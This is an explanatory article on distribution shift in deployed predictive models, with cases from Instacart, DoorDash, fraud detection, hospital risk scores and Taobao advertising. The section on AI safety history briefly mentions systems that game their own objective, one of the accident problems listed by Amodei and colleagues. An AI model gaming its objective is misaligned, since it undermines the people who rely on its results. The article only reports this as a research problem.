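# Distribution shift in deployed predictive models: cases from online retail, hospitals and self-driving cars

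## What distribution shift is and how it makes a model worse

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. A predictive model is a computer program that uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether a shop still has an item on the shelf, whether a patient will get worse overnight, or whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian. Its rules come from past examples, so its accuracy depends on how closely current data resemble those examples. When customers, patients or roads change, or when people use the model in a new place, its accuracy can fall even though the program has not changed. Researchers also use "dataset shift" and "drift" to mean much the same thing.

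### Fitting, testing and deploying

Developers start with a table of past cases. Each row holds some inputs, written x (such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results), and an outcome, written y (such as whether that patient died within a month). Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. A flexible enough model could get every row right by memorising the table, so developers hold some rows back, fit the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out rows. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the held-out score is good enough, the model goes into use.

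If a model gets 90% of 5,000 held-out cases right, ordinary sampling theory puts its true accuracy within about one percentage point of that figure. This calculation treats the 5,000 cases as random draws from the same source that will supply all future cases. Developers usually get their held-out cases by shuffling one dataset and cutting it in two, which makes the two parts resemble each other but doesn't ensure that next year's customers will resemble either. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues point out in the preface to their 2009 collection, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, that textbook methods assume they will. *Causality matters in medical imaging* states that performance in use can be arbitrarily poor without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

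A model's accuracy can fall even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images. On test data with four daytime images for every night image, its accuracy is 90%. If the detector is then used in cars that drive mostly in the evening, and three in five images are taken at night, its accuracy drops to 80%. The detector is still as accurate on each kind of image as it was before, but the 90% was an average for the mix of images in the test data, and the mix in these cars is different.

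### Covariate, label and concept shift

The source of the data has a mathematical description, the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of input x occurring together with outcome y. There are two equivalent ways to split it into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first line, P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given that input, which is what most predictive models estimate. In the second, P(y) is how common the outcome is overall (doctors call it prevalence), and P(x|y) is how common each input is among cases with a given outcome. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in P(x, y) between training and use. Three kinds of shift differ in which factor changed and which stayed the same.

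Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a grocery site that built its model on customers in city flats starts delivering to suburban families, whose baskets are larger. A diabetes clinic adopts a heart-risk calculator developed in a general practice. A car trained to recognise cyclists in dry weather drives through its first snow, which changes how cyclists look in the image but not which objects are cyclists.

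Covariate shift does not change the relation the model estimates, so in principle it need not make the model worse, as Amos Storkey argues in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. His example is a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the lung-cancer risk of a person whose own habits stay the same. A model with the right risk for every habit would need no repair. Real models are approximations, though. A straight line fitted to points from the left end of a curve will be accurate there and inaccurate on the right. Covariate shift can therefore do damage by bringing in more of the hard cases, as with the night images, or cases from a region where the model's predictions were never much better than guesses.

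Label shift, which belongs to the second factoring, occurs when P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In winter, more of the people who come in coughing have influenza, but their symptoms are the same as in summer. A shop's fraud filter faces label shift when thieves place twice as many fake orders in December by their usual methods. Software that predicts whether a person at the kerb will step into the road faces it when a self-driving car passes a school at closing time. The shift can also be present from the first day of deployment. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on data that was half spam, although spam makes up a tenth of real mail.

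In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. A search for "mask" on a shopping site probably meant a costume in October 2019 and a face covering the following April. A new treatment can halve the risk of death for patients whose charts look just like those of last year's patients. When a town turns a junction into an all-way stop, drivers on the main road who used to go straight through will now brake. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three shifts to handle. One reason is that the old examples now have the wrong labels, so collecting more of them does not help.

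There is a wrinkle in these definitions. Bayes' rule connects the two factorings:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

If P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, P(y|x) generally changes too. Label shift therefore also changes the right prediction for a given input, which makes it look like concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the two by the direction of causation. A disease causes its symptoms, so for diagnosis they start from P(y)P(x|y) and call a change concept shift only if the symptoms the disease produces change. A change in P(y|x) that comes only from a new prevalence counts as label shift.

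The kind of shift matters a good deal for a model that stays fixed between updates, because a label shift of known size can be corrected with simple arithmetic, while a concept shift usually requires new data. Many authors separate "real" drift, in which P(y|x) changes, from "virtual" drift, in which only the inputs change. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, holds that the difference is not essential in practice, which may be fair for a system that keeps learning from new outcomes.

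Pure cases are probably uncommon, though Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the simple kinds, and too hard to solve. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures instead that, in medicine, the sources of shift occur together more often than not. For instance, a new rule about which patients are eligible can change the mix of patients, the prevalence and the relation between the two at once. The second view looks more realistic for hospitals. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Identifying the type of shift often takes outside knowledge of what happened.

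### One alarm at two prevalences

Label shift is the easiest kind to show with numbers. For example, a hospital alarm might catch 80% of the patients who have a condition and wrongly flag 10% of those who don't. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients at a hospital where 7% have the condition and 1,000 at another where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 7% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
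| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 56 | 16 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| All alarms | 149 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 38% | 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the share of a model's alarms that are correct. With s for the share of true cases caught, f for the share of other patients wrongly flagged and p for the prevalence, the formula is

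positive predictive value = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

The alarm performs the same in both columns, catching 80% and misfiring on 10%. Yet a nurse answers fewer than two false alarms for each real one in the first hospital and about six in the second. Nurses in the second hospital have good reason to trust the alarm less, but a developer who looks only at the 80% and the 10% won't know why.

The correction is simple if the new prevalence is known. An alarm from this system is eight times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by eight. At 7% prevalence, the odds before the alarm are 7 to 93, or 0.075, and the alarm raises them to 0.60, a probability of 38%. At 2% prevalence, the same calculation gives 14%. Storkey describes the general correction, which keeps P(x|y) and replaces the old P(y) with the new one. If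 the new prevalence is unknown, it has to be estimated from the new inputs, which makes the answer less certain.

The error rates of real tests, unlike those of this alarm, can change with prevalence. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) mentions systematic reviews in which the share of true cases caught and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared both varied with prevalence. Where a disease is rare, the patients who have it may also be less severely ill and harder to detect, in which case P(x|y) has changed too.

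### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Many models output a probability, and the user sets the threshold for an alarm. Two measures of quality matter for these models, and a shift can make one much worse while barely changing the other.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some medical papers call AUROC the c-statistic. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the event.

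AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted probability leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same even though every predicted risk is now half what it was. A change in prevalence also leaves AUROC unchanged, as van Amsterdam shows in a short proof. AUROC is calculated only from the share of positive cases caught and the share of negative cases falsely flagged at each threshold. Each share is calculated within its own group, so changing the ratio of positives to negatives affects neither. Calibration, however, can change with prevalence. If the alarm above reported a 38% risk with each alert, that figure would be right in the first hospital but too high in the second, where the true risk would be 14%.

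EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk over a decade. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem. A change in the mix of patients cannot by itself explain why predicted risk rose while the death rate fell. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare probably lowered the risk for patients with the same characteristics, which would make this both covariate shift and concept shift.

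Wrong probabilities matter because people often decide what to do by whether a probability passes a threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year heart risk, tested on two million patients. The models had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Developers of machine-learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other measure of performance, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery.

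The reverse can happen under covariate shift. Van Amsterdam also proves that a model that gives the right probability for every input stays calibrated however the mix of inputs changes, as long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. Its AUROC may still rise or fall, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites tests of 104 cardiovascular models on clinical-trial patients, who tend to be similar. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the similarity of the patients explained roughly a third of the fall.

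Van Amsterdam draws a rule of thumb from these two results. A diagnostic model infers a cause from its symptoms, so a new mix of patients should upset its calibration but not its AUROC. A prognostic model predicts what will follow from a patient's condition, so a new mix should change its AUROC but not its calibration. He checked the part about AUROC against 1,170 tests of 342 published heart models. As predicted, AUROC varied more among the prognostic models, with about eight times the variance. However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the data held no usable figures on calibration. The rule can suggest what has changed but doesn't always hold, since EuroSCORE is a prognostic model that kept its AUROC and lost its calibration. When a prognostic model behaves like that, something more than the mix of patients has probably changed.

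### Shifts over time and from place to place

The speed of a shift determines how much warning there is and how useful old data remain. A sudden shift replaces one pattern with another at a definite moment. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. In a gradual shift, the old and new patterns overlap for a time as the new one slowly takes over. Žliobaitė notes that the first few cases of the new pattern are easily mistaken for random noise. Other shifts happen in many small steps, each too small to notice alone, as when a machine wears out.

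A recurring shift brings back an earlier pattern, such as holiday shopping. Žliobaitė would not count a season that arrives on a known date as a recurring shift, since a developer can build the calendar into the model. Her borderline case is ice cream, because sales peak every summer but the starting week varies with the weather. Old data is worth keeping when patterns recur, but it may be useless after a sudden and permanent change.

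The usual answer to all of these is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data. Retraining works less well when a model's output influences its later data, which is called a feedback loop. Suppose doctors act on a model's warnings and save some of the patients it flagged. The recorded death rate among flagged patients falls, so the original predictions look too high, and a new model fitted to those records would predict a fairly low risk for such patients. Van Calster and colleagues remark that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

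Distribution shift can occur between places even at the same point in time. The same 2023 paper describes ovarian tumour patients at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of tumours at specialist cancer centres were malignant, compared with 10% at other centres. Average patient age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Researchers check for such problems through external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time that was not used to build it. One good result is limited evidence because it comes from one setting at one date. Van Amsterdam argues that if AUROC and calibration both hold steady at a new site, the most likely explanation is that the site was too similar to the old one to be much of a test.

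Car makers address the problem by restricting a driving system to its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is approved to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its wording from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits. Guidance from the University of York adds the harder requirement that the vehicle detect when these conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control to a human driver.

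### Where the idea came from

The oldest of the terms is "concept drift", which Žliobaitė credits to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger on learning from noisy data. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000. In 2006 a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, discussed what to do when test and training inputs have different distributions. It led to the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that introduced the name "dataset shift". When Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the field a few years later, they found half a dozen names for the same idea. They also found at least one published definition of covariate shift under which P(y|x) changes, though the term usually means that P(y|x) stays the same.

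*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced distribution shift to the AI safety literature as a named problem. The paper listed five research problems related to accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. These were side effects, systems that game their own objective, oversight when frequent human checks are impractical, safe exploration, and "robustness to distributional shift". The running example was an office-cleaning robot. If it had learned to clean on factory floors, it might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it had never encountered one before.

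Amodei and colleagues focused on errors that nobody notices, whereas earlier work had mostly treated shift as a loss of accuracy. They wrote that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly with background noise and is often highly confident in its mistakes. A medical classifier could likewise give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human checks it. They therefore wanted a model to perform well often on unfamiliar data, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. They were also wary of corrections that assume covariate shift, in which P(y|x) stays the same. In their setting, few or no outcomes are recorded in the new environment, so no one can test this assumption. If it is false, the corrected model's errors can go unnoticed just as the original's did.

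## Instacart's stock predictions in spring 2020

Instacart delivers groceries in North America from stores it does not own. A customer orders in the company's app, and a paid shopper then collects the items from an ordinary supermarket. Ordering does not reserve the items, and Instacart cannot see the shelves while the customer is choosing, so it uses a model to estimate whether each product will be there when the shopper arrives. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, panic buying emptied shelves faster than the model could adjust.

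### How the model worked

*Predictive Inventory Availability* (Rao, Prasad and Stanley, 2019), an Instacart patent application, describes a model that learns from past orders. Each training example records whether a shopper found a particular item in a particular store. The inputs include the time of day, the day of the week, the product's department and popularity, and the time since a shopper last found it or last failed to. The output is a probability. AI Data Analytics Network's *Instacart* repeats an example from the company's engineers, in which a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a shopper will find the item.

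Instacart scored hundreds of millions of items this way, counting the same product in two stores as two items. In VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems*, Mark Schaaf, then the chief technology officer, says the company used the scores to remove items from the storefront when shoppers were unlikely to find them, and to let customers choose a replacement in advance when an item was in doubt. Under the patent application, the app could also send the shopper to a different store if the score was low, or tell a shopper who hadn't found the item to keep looking if the score was high. A score that was too high could therefore waste the shopper's time as well as disappoint the customer.

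### How empty shelves led to wrong predictions

*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the predictions became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March. Customers who used to buy toilet paper only occasionally began stockpiling it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Orders were up 500% over the previous year, and the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month, according to Schaaf in Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Supply chains and staffing were also disrupted, so stock levels swung rapidly.

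The model used the previous 30 days of orders, and in the third week of March most of those days were from before the rush. If shoppers had found a brand of toilet paper on 95% of their visits in February, that history would still produce a high score. The app would then offer the toilet paper without a warning, more customers than usual would order it, and shoppers would arrive at an empty shelf. New failures to find items did enter the data, but at first the earlier successes outweighed them. The errors probably fell most heavily on the products people wanted most, because the same rush emptied the shelves and increased orders. Schaaf recalled that the shortages also moved between products, from hand sanitiser one week to flour the next.

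Instacart wrote in a later series of posts that customers received incomplete deliveries and that cancellations caused by missing items rose sharply. It found that customers whose orders were complete were twice as likely to come back as those with many items missing, and that the effect was stronger for new customers. Spring 2020 presumably brought in many new customers. Even so, Instacart made a net profit of about $10 million in April, after losing $300 million in 2019, according to a report cited by VentureBeat.

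### What fell from 93% to 61%

In June 2020, Vanian reported the best-known figure from this case, a fall from 93% to 61%. It is often misreported as a fall in the model's accuracy. For example, Bennett, Balusu and colleagues (2022) write in *The Silent Problem* that Instacart's models had a 93% "accuracy rate" that shrank to 61%. The mistake is easy to make because Vanian's own sentence refers to "the accuracy of a metric".

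The metric was the found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find on the shelf. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* uses that name and gives nearly the same numbers, above 90% before the pandemic and 60% in late March.

The found rate can fall while the model's predictions stay well calibrated. If the model gives each of 100 ordered items a 61% chance of being found, and shoppers find 61 of them, the probabilities are accurate but the found rate is poor. Conversely, hiding every item with a score below 0.99 could produce an excellent found rate even if most of the hidden items were on the shelf, because customers can't order hidden items and the found rate counts only what they order. The found rate is closer to the positive predictive value of an "in stock" listing, weighted by what people order.

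The fall of 32 percentage points therefore reflects both emptier shelves and worse predictions. Instacart wrote that the gap between predicted availability and what shoppers found grew, but it did not give the gap's size.

### Why it was mainly concept shift

Instacart's accounts do not classify the shift, but it appears to have been mainly a change in P(y|x), the chance of finding an item given the model's inputs. In February, toilet paper that shoppers had found on 95% of visits over the past month, most recently the day before, was almost certainly on the shelf. In late March, toilet paper with the same inputs was much less likely to be there.

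Label shift alone doesn't explain the failure. It would have meant more missing items, but of the same sorts as before, such as niche products with patchy records. In March the missing items included staples that had been in steady supply, so P(x|y) changed as well. There was also some covariate shift, since baskets grew and their contents changed, but it can't explain much of the failure because the products that filled the new baskets had presumably been among the easiest to predict.

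The concept shift occurred partly because the model's inputs did not include the number of packs in the store. They included only an indirect measure of it, which was whether shoppers had found the item before. If the inputs had included every delivery and sale, their relation to empty shelves might have hardly changed.

### How engineers noticed and what they changed

Engineers noticed the problem when the found rate fell. Shoppers mark each item as found or not found, so the company learned the true outcome soon after each prediction. Teams that monitor models often don't get outcomes this quickly.

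The engineers then retrained the model on more recent data. Vanian writes that they cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, while Schaaf said they cut it from 30 days to a week, and in some cases to three days. The engineers also began to score items every hour, instead of every two hours (VentureBeat) or three (Vanian). Scoring more often applies the model's existing rules to newer inputs, such as that morning's misses, whereas retraining changes the rules. The engineers also tuned the settings that control how the model learns, and more than doubled the number of products it scored.

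The app also began removing items from search results when they were probably out of stock, so a customer looking for baking yeast in early April might have seen none. It put "out of stock" badges on other items. A new tool let retailers submit their purchase limits so that the app could apply the same limits as the store.

By 9 June, the found rate was back to about 85%, and Schaaf later told Progressive Grocer that it was above 90%. It is unclear how much of this was due to retraining, because shelves filled up again as the panic eased, and hiding items that might be out of stock raises the found rate even if the model is no better. A fair test would have run the old and new models on the same weeks, but Instacart reported no such comparison for its spring repairs.

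### Fresher data or more data

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director and one of the inventors on the patent application, told Vanian that the company had to balance the amount of data it used against how recent the data was. In a simplified example, customers order an item three times a day from one store, and the model estimates the chance of finding it as the share of those orders in which shoppers did. The true chance is 90%, then drops overnight to 50%.

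| | 30-day window | 3-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the window | 90 | 9 |
| Average estimate before the drop (truth: 90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Typical random error before the drop | 3 points | 10 points |
| Average estimate five days after the drop (truth: 50%) | 83% | 50% |
| Typical random error five days after the drop | 4 points | 17 points |

When the true chance p is steady, the typical random error with n orders is √(p(1 − p)/n), so ten times as many orders cut it by a factor of about three. The long window is clearly better before the drop. Five days after the drop, the long window still includes 25 days from before it, and its estimate is 33 points too high. The short window is right on average but erratic, with a typical error of 17 points, about half the long window's error.

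For an item that customers order once a week, a three-day window will usually contain no orders. Real models reduce this problem by learning from many similar products, but their developers still have to choose how far back the data should go.

DoorDash, an American company that mainly delivers restaurant meals, mispredicted delivery times because the roads had emptied and drivers were arriving sooner. In Fortune's *How DoorDash and Zipcar pivoted during the pandemic* (2021), Alok Gupta of DoorDash recalled cutting the training data from three months to two weeks or even two days, and accepting more noise at first. Zipcar, a car-sharing company, had the opposite problem when driving resumed, because its lockdown data was fairly recent but no longer useful. It discarded that data and used data from holiday periods instead.

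For DoorDash's demand forecasts, however, a longer window worked better. The old model, trained on eight weeks of data, severely underpredicted orders once restrictions began. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, expected that using less pre-pandemic data would help, but it either made no difference or made the forecasts worse. Extending the window to a year significantly improved them. The model is designed to forecast slightly high or low in a chosen proportion of cases. In a three-week test, the new version kept that proportion within its target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. Cai had also changed the model's settings and inputs, so the longer window does not account for the whole gain.

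The two results are compatible. The demand model received recent demand as an input, so its predictions could reflect a surge even when most of its training examples were old. Cai was also working after the first shock, when demand had become more predictable. The old delivery times were recorded on roads full of traffic, so they were inaccurate for the same trips in spring 2020.

### A different window for each product

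Instacart eventually stopped using the same time window for every item. The second post in its series describes a new model with three parts, the first of which estimates an item's usual availability. This part starts with the most recent orders from the nearest stores, then adds older orders and more distant stores until it has enough data. A week of orders at one store may be enough for organic bananas, while a rarely bought product may need 180 days of orders from the whole country.

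The second part estimates how far availability over the past half-day to 30 days has departed from the usual level. The third works in real time, using the latest report from a shopper or retailer and the usual restocking time for that type of product. Only items with a report in the past ten hours, about 1% of the total, get a real-time score. Scoring the rest less often cut computing costs by about 80%. Instacart reported that the new model did better in offline and live tests, but published no accuracy figures.

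The company also found that it could respond before a model had learned from new data by changing the score an item needs to appear for sale. Raising this threshold means that customers see fewer items, but shoppers find more of what customers order. In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott describes a shortage of baby formula in which the team adjusted the threshold only for formula. This does not correct the probabilities, but it limits the harm while new data come in. Prescott writes that with the new systems, the quality of orders returned to its pre-pandemic level.

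### Other models in the same months

The shock reached well beyond groceries. In mid-April 2020, the top ten searches on Amazon were all for toilet paper, masks and cleaning products, according to Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Phone cases and Lego had dropped out of the top ten within days, without the warning that retailers have before a planned sale.

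At Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in a quarter. The company's algorithms had not yet adjusted to the new tastes, but they only made suggestions to human stylists, who chose what to send. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that the stylists compensated by anticipating what customers wanted. Instacart had no person checking each listing in the same way.

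Banks also reported problems in an August 2020 survey, described in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them said the pandemic had made their models perform worse, but the survey did not measure how much worse.

Fraud models were especially vulnerable to the shift because they flag unusual purchases, and many honest purchases had become unusual. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace, which sells fraud detection software, had to rework its models after surges in orders for power tools and gardening supplies, which would previously have set off alerts. Fraudsters also change their methods whenever a system blocks them, so *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) treats drift in these models as nearly constant, even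 without a pandemic.

Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, measured how much a fraud model's performance can decline when nobody updates it. They trained a model on card payments from 2018, supplied by a major French bank, and tested it on other payments from 2018 and on payments from 2020. Between the two tests, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 in one country and from 0.94 to 0.76 in another. With the threshold set to flag as many payments as there were frauds, the share of correct alarms fell by an even larger proportion, from 22% to under 1% in the first country and from 17% to about 0.5% in the second.

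The pandemic was probably only part of the reason. Fraudsters had two years to change their methods, and the 2018 and 2020 payments came from separate datasets, which may have differed in other ways. The test was also offline, and a bank would be unlikely to go two years without updating such a model. Thimonier and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what legitimate payments look like, hoping their performance would decline less. One of them, ECOD, had an AUROC of 0.62 in the first country in both years, but this was still lower than the outdated model's 0.66.

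## Recommendation and advertising models during sales and changing tastes

Online shops use recommendation and advertising models to estimate how likely each shopper is to click on or buy a product. These models can fail during a sale, even though the shop sets the date, because these likelihoods can change within hours and change back a few days later. The best-documented case comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the shopping site Taobao.

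### From a prediction to a place on the page

When a shopper opens a page, the system gathers candidate products and a model scores each one. The model usually predicts the chance that the shopper will click and the chance that a click will lead to a purchase. The industry calls the average of the second the conversion rate. The system then combines the two predictions into one score and sorts the products by it. PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* describes a Taobao system that decides for each search how much weight to give each prediction, which engineers used to set by hand. In the test, this raised the value of goods sold by 0.36%.

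An ad's placement depends on how much the advertiser bids as well as how likely people are to click. According to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), advertisers bid and pay only for responses that the site can measure, such as clicks. An ad with a bid of 50 cents per click and a 2% chance of a click is therefore worth an average of one cent to the site each time it appears. An ad with a bid of 30 cents and a 4% chance is worth 1.2 cents, so it gets the better place.

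Recommendations only have to be in the right order, but an advertising system also uses the predicted probabilities, so calibration matters more. If a merchant earns $30 from each sale and the model predicts a 1% chance that a click leads to a sale, the estimated value of the click is 30 cents. If the true chance is 3%, the click is worth 90 cents, and a system that bids for the merchant will bid too little.

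### How quickly a model goes out of date

Shops and advertising companies often retrain these models. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Twitter, attributes shifts in advertising data to seasons and changes in campaigns, among other causes, and calls continuous training the predominant response. Shopee, a shopping site, updates the ranking model for its homepage search every day. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports that training takes one hour a day, or two with the method it proposes.

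"Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook" (2014) reports an early measurement of how click-prediction models lose accuracy as they age. Facebook trained models on one day of data and tested them on the days that followed. Accuracy declined as the gap grew, and training daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. The error measure was normalised entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily and equals 1 for a model that predicts the average click rate for every ad. For comparison, the paper's new type of model improved on older ones by just over 3%, which the company considered significant.

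*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a new model for ad clicks. The researchers stopped training the model but kept feeding it each user's latest history, then tested it up to four days later. Its lead over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The lead was 0.81% in their main offline comparison, so four days without training would remove about a quarter of it. They now adjust the model every day on the latest three days of data, although preparation and deployment still leave it one to two days behind. In a week-long live test, the new model brought 2.96% more clicks, and a reverse test a month later confirmed the gains. Those results mainly reflect the new design, but they suggest that daily updates kept the lead from shrinking.

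A model can go out of date even when its inputs are current. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a search-advertising model that was six months old lost 3.40 points of its gain, while using old summaries of users' histories reduced the gain much less. Together with the result from Ploshkin and colleagues, this suggests some concept shift, since newer inputs did not make up for the older model's learned rules. New ads that were not in the old model's training data could also explain part of the loss.

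A recently trained model can also recommend outdated items. Google Discover, a personalised feed, began to filter out items that had been replaced by newer ones or had lost users' interest. User reports of stale items fell by 54.9%, according to *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026).

### Purchases that arrive days after the click

Instacart learned whether an item was on the shelf as soon as a shopper looked for it. A shop that predicts purchases often has to wait longer to learn the outcome, because someone may click on a coat on Monday and buy it on Thursday. Until Thursday, the training data show a click without a purchase, which *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls a "fake negative". These errors make the newest data understate sales.

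*MTL-MHOL* (2026) reports the delay between a shopper first seeing an ad and making a purchase or other conversion, using a dataset from the advertising company Criteo. Of the conversions within 12 days, 23.1% came after one to four days, 18.7% after four to eight, and 12.6% after eight to twelve. The remaining 46% or so came within the first day, although the paper's text says a large majority did. Delays differ between businesses, and for two companies whose data are private, the longest was under 23 hours.

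Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, with delays like Criteo's. After one day, only 0.9% of clicks have a recorded purchase, and a model trained on those labels without correction would predict less than half the true rate. After 12 days the labels are nearly complete, but the data are 12 days old. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes much of the research on late labels as an attempt to balance incomplete labels against old data.

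Ktena and colleagues dealt with late labels when predicting clicks on ads. They first label every example negative. When a positive response arrives, they add a second copy labeled positive, and they weight the examples to offset the resulting distortion. A cruder correction for purchases is to divide the observed rate by the share of purchases that normally come within a day. If that share is 46%, dividing an observed 0.9% by 0.46 recovers the true rate of 2%. This works only if the pattern of delays stays the same. Suppose that in a sale the true rate is 4% and shoppers hurry, so that 80% of purchases come within a day. The observed rate is then 3.2%, and dividing by 0.46 gives 7% instead of 4%.

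### Taobao's sale days

Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, which together took up about half the year, according to *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a production model in Alibaba's display advertising that predicted whether a click on an ad would lead to a purchase within three days. The model learned from new data every day, but during the big June sale its AUROC fell by as much as 10%, and it predicted only a third of the purchases that took place.

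The purchase rate follows a similar pattern in each sale. It dips beforehand, presumably because shoppers are waiting for the discount, then surges and finally returns to normal. Daily training handles this poorly because the newest data just before the sale come from the dip, and by the time the model has been trained on purchases from the sale, the sale may be over.

Chan and colleagues tested several models on data from 6 September 2022, during a promotion called the 9.9 Sales. The production model predicted 47% of the actual number of purchases. The purchase rate on 28 May, a day without a sale, was 58% of the rate on 6 September, so a model calibrated to an ordinary day should have predicted about 58%. The production model did worse, perhaps because it had learned from the dip or because late purchases were missing from its newest data.

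The size of the error also varied by product category. On 31 October 2022, during the build-up to Double 11, Taobao's largest sale, the production model predicted 15% of the actual purchases of women's shoes and 5% of those of sports shoes. If a click on either had a true 3% chance of leading to a sale, the model would have predicted about 0.46% for women's shoes and 0.16% for sports shoes. With equal profit per sale, sports shoes would have looked about a third as valuable, and their ads would have lost places they should have won.

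Chan and colleagues list label shift among their paper's keywords, and it describes the difference between one sale and another fairly well. In their data, clicks by one group of shoppers on one category made up 0.96% of the clicks without a purchase during an August sale and 1.10% during a September sale, but only 0.02% on an ordinary day. The move from an ordinary day to a sale therefore changes P(x|y) as well as P(y). It probably involves concept shift too, since a discount can persuade shoppers to buy something they would have passed over the week before.

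Sales affect clicks less predictably. In *MOEF*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2021) tracked the variety of product categories that shoppers searched for during four promotions and found that it fluctuated sharply and differently each time. At the time, shops mostly handled promotions by adding special models, and experts had to judge when to switch them on. Yet the click models that Pan and colleagues tested were no worse at ranking during promotions. One standard model had an AUROC of 0.714 on promotion days and 0.708 on normal days, perhaps because its training data included Double 11 and other sales.

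### Borrowing from earlier sales

Purchase data from earlier sales are complete because the late purchases have already been recorded. Chan and colleagues therefore built a system that finds past days similar to the current one and uses data from those days to adjust the production model.

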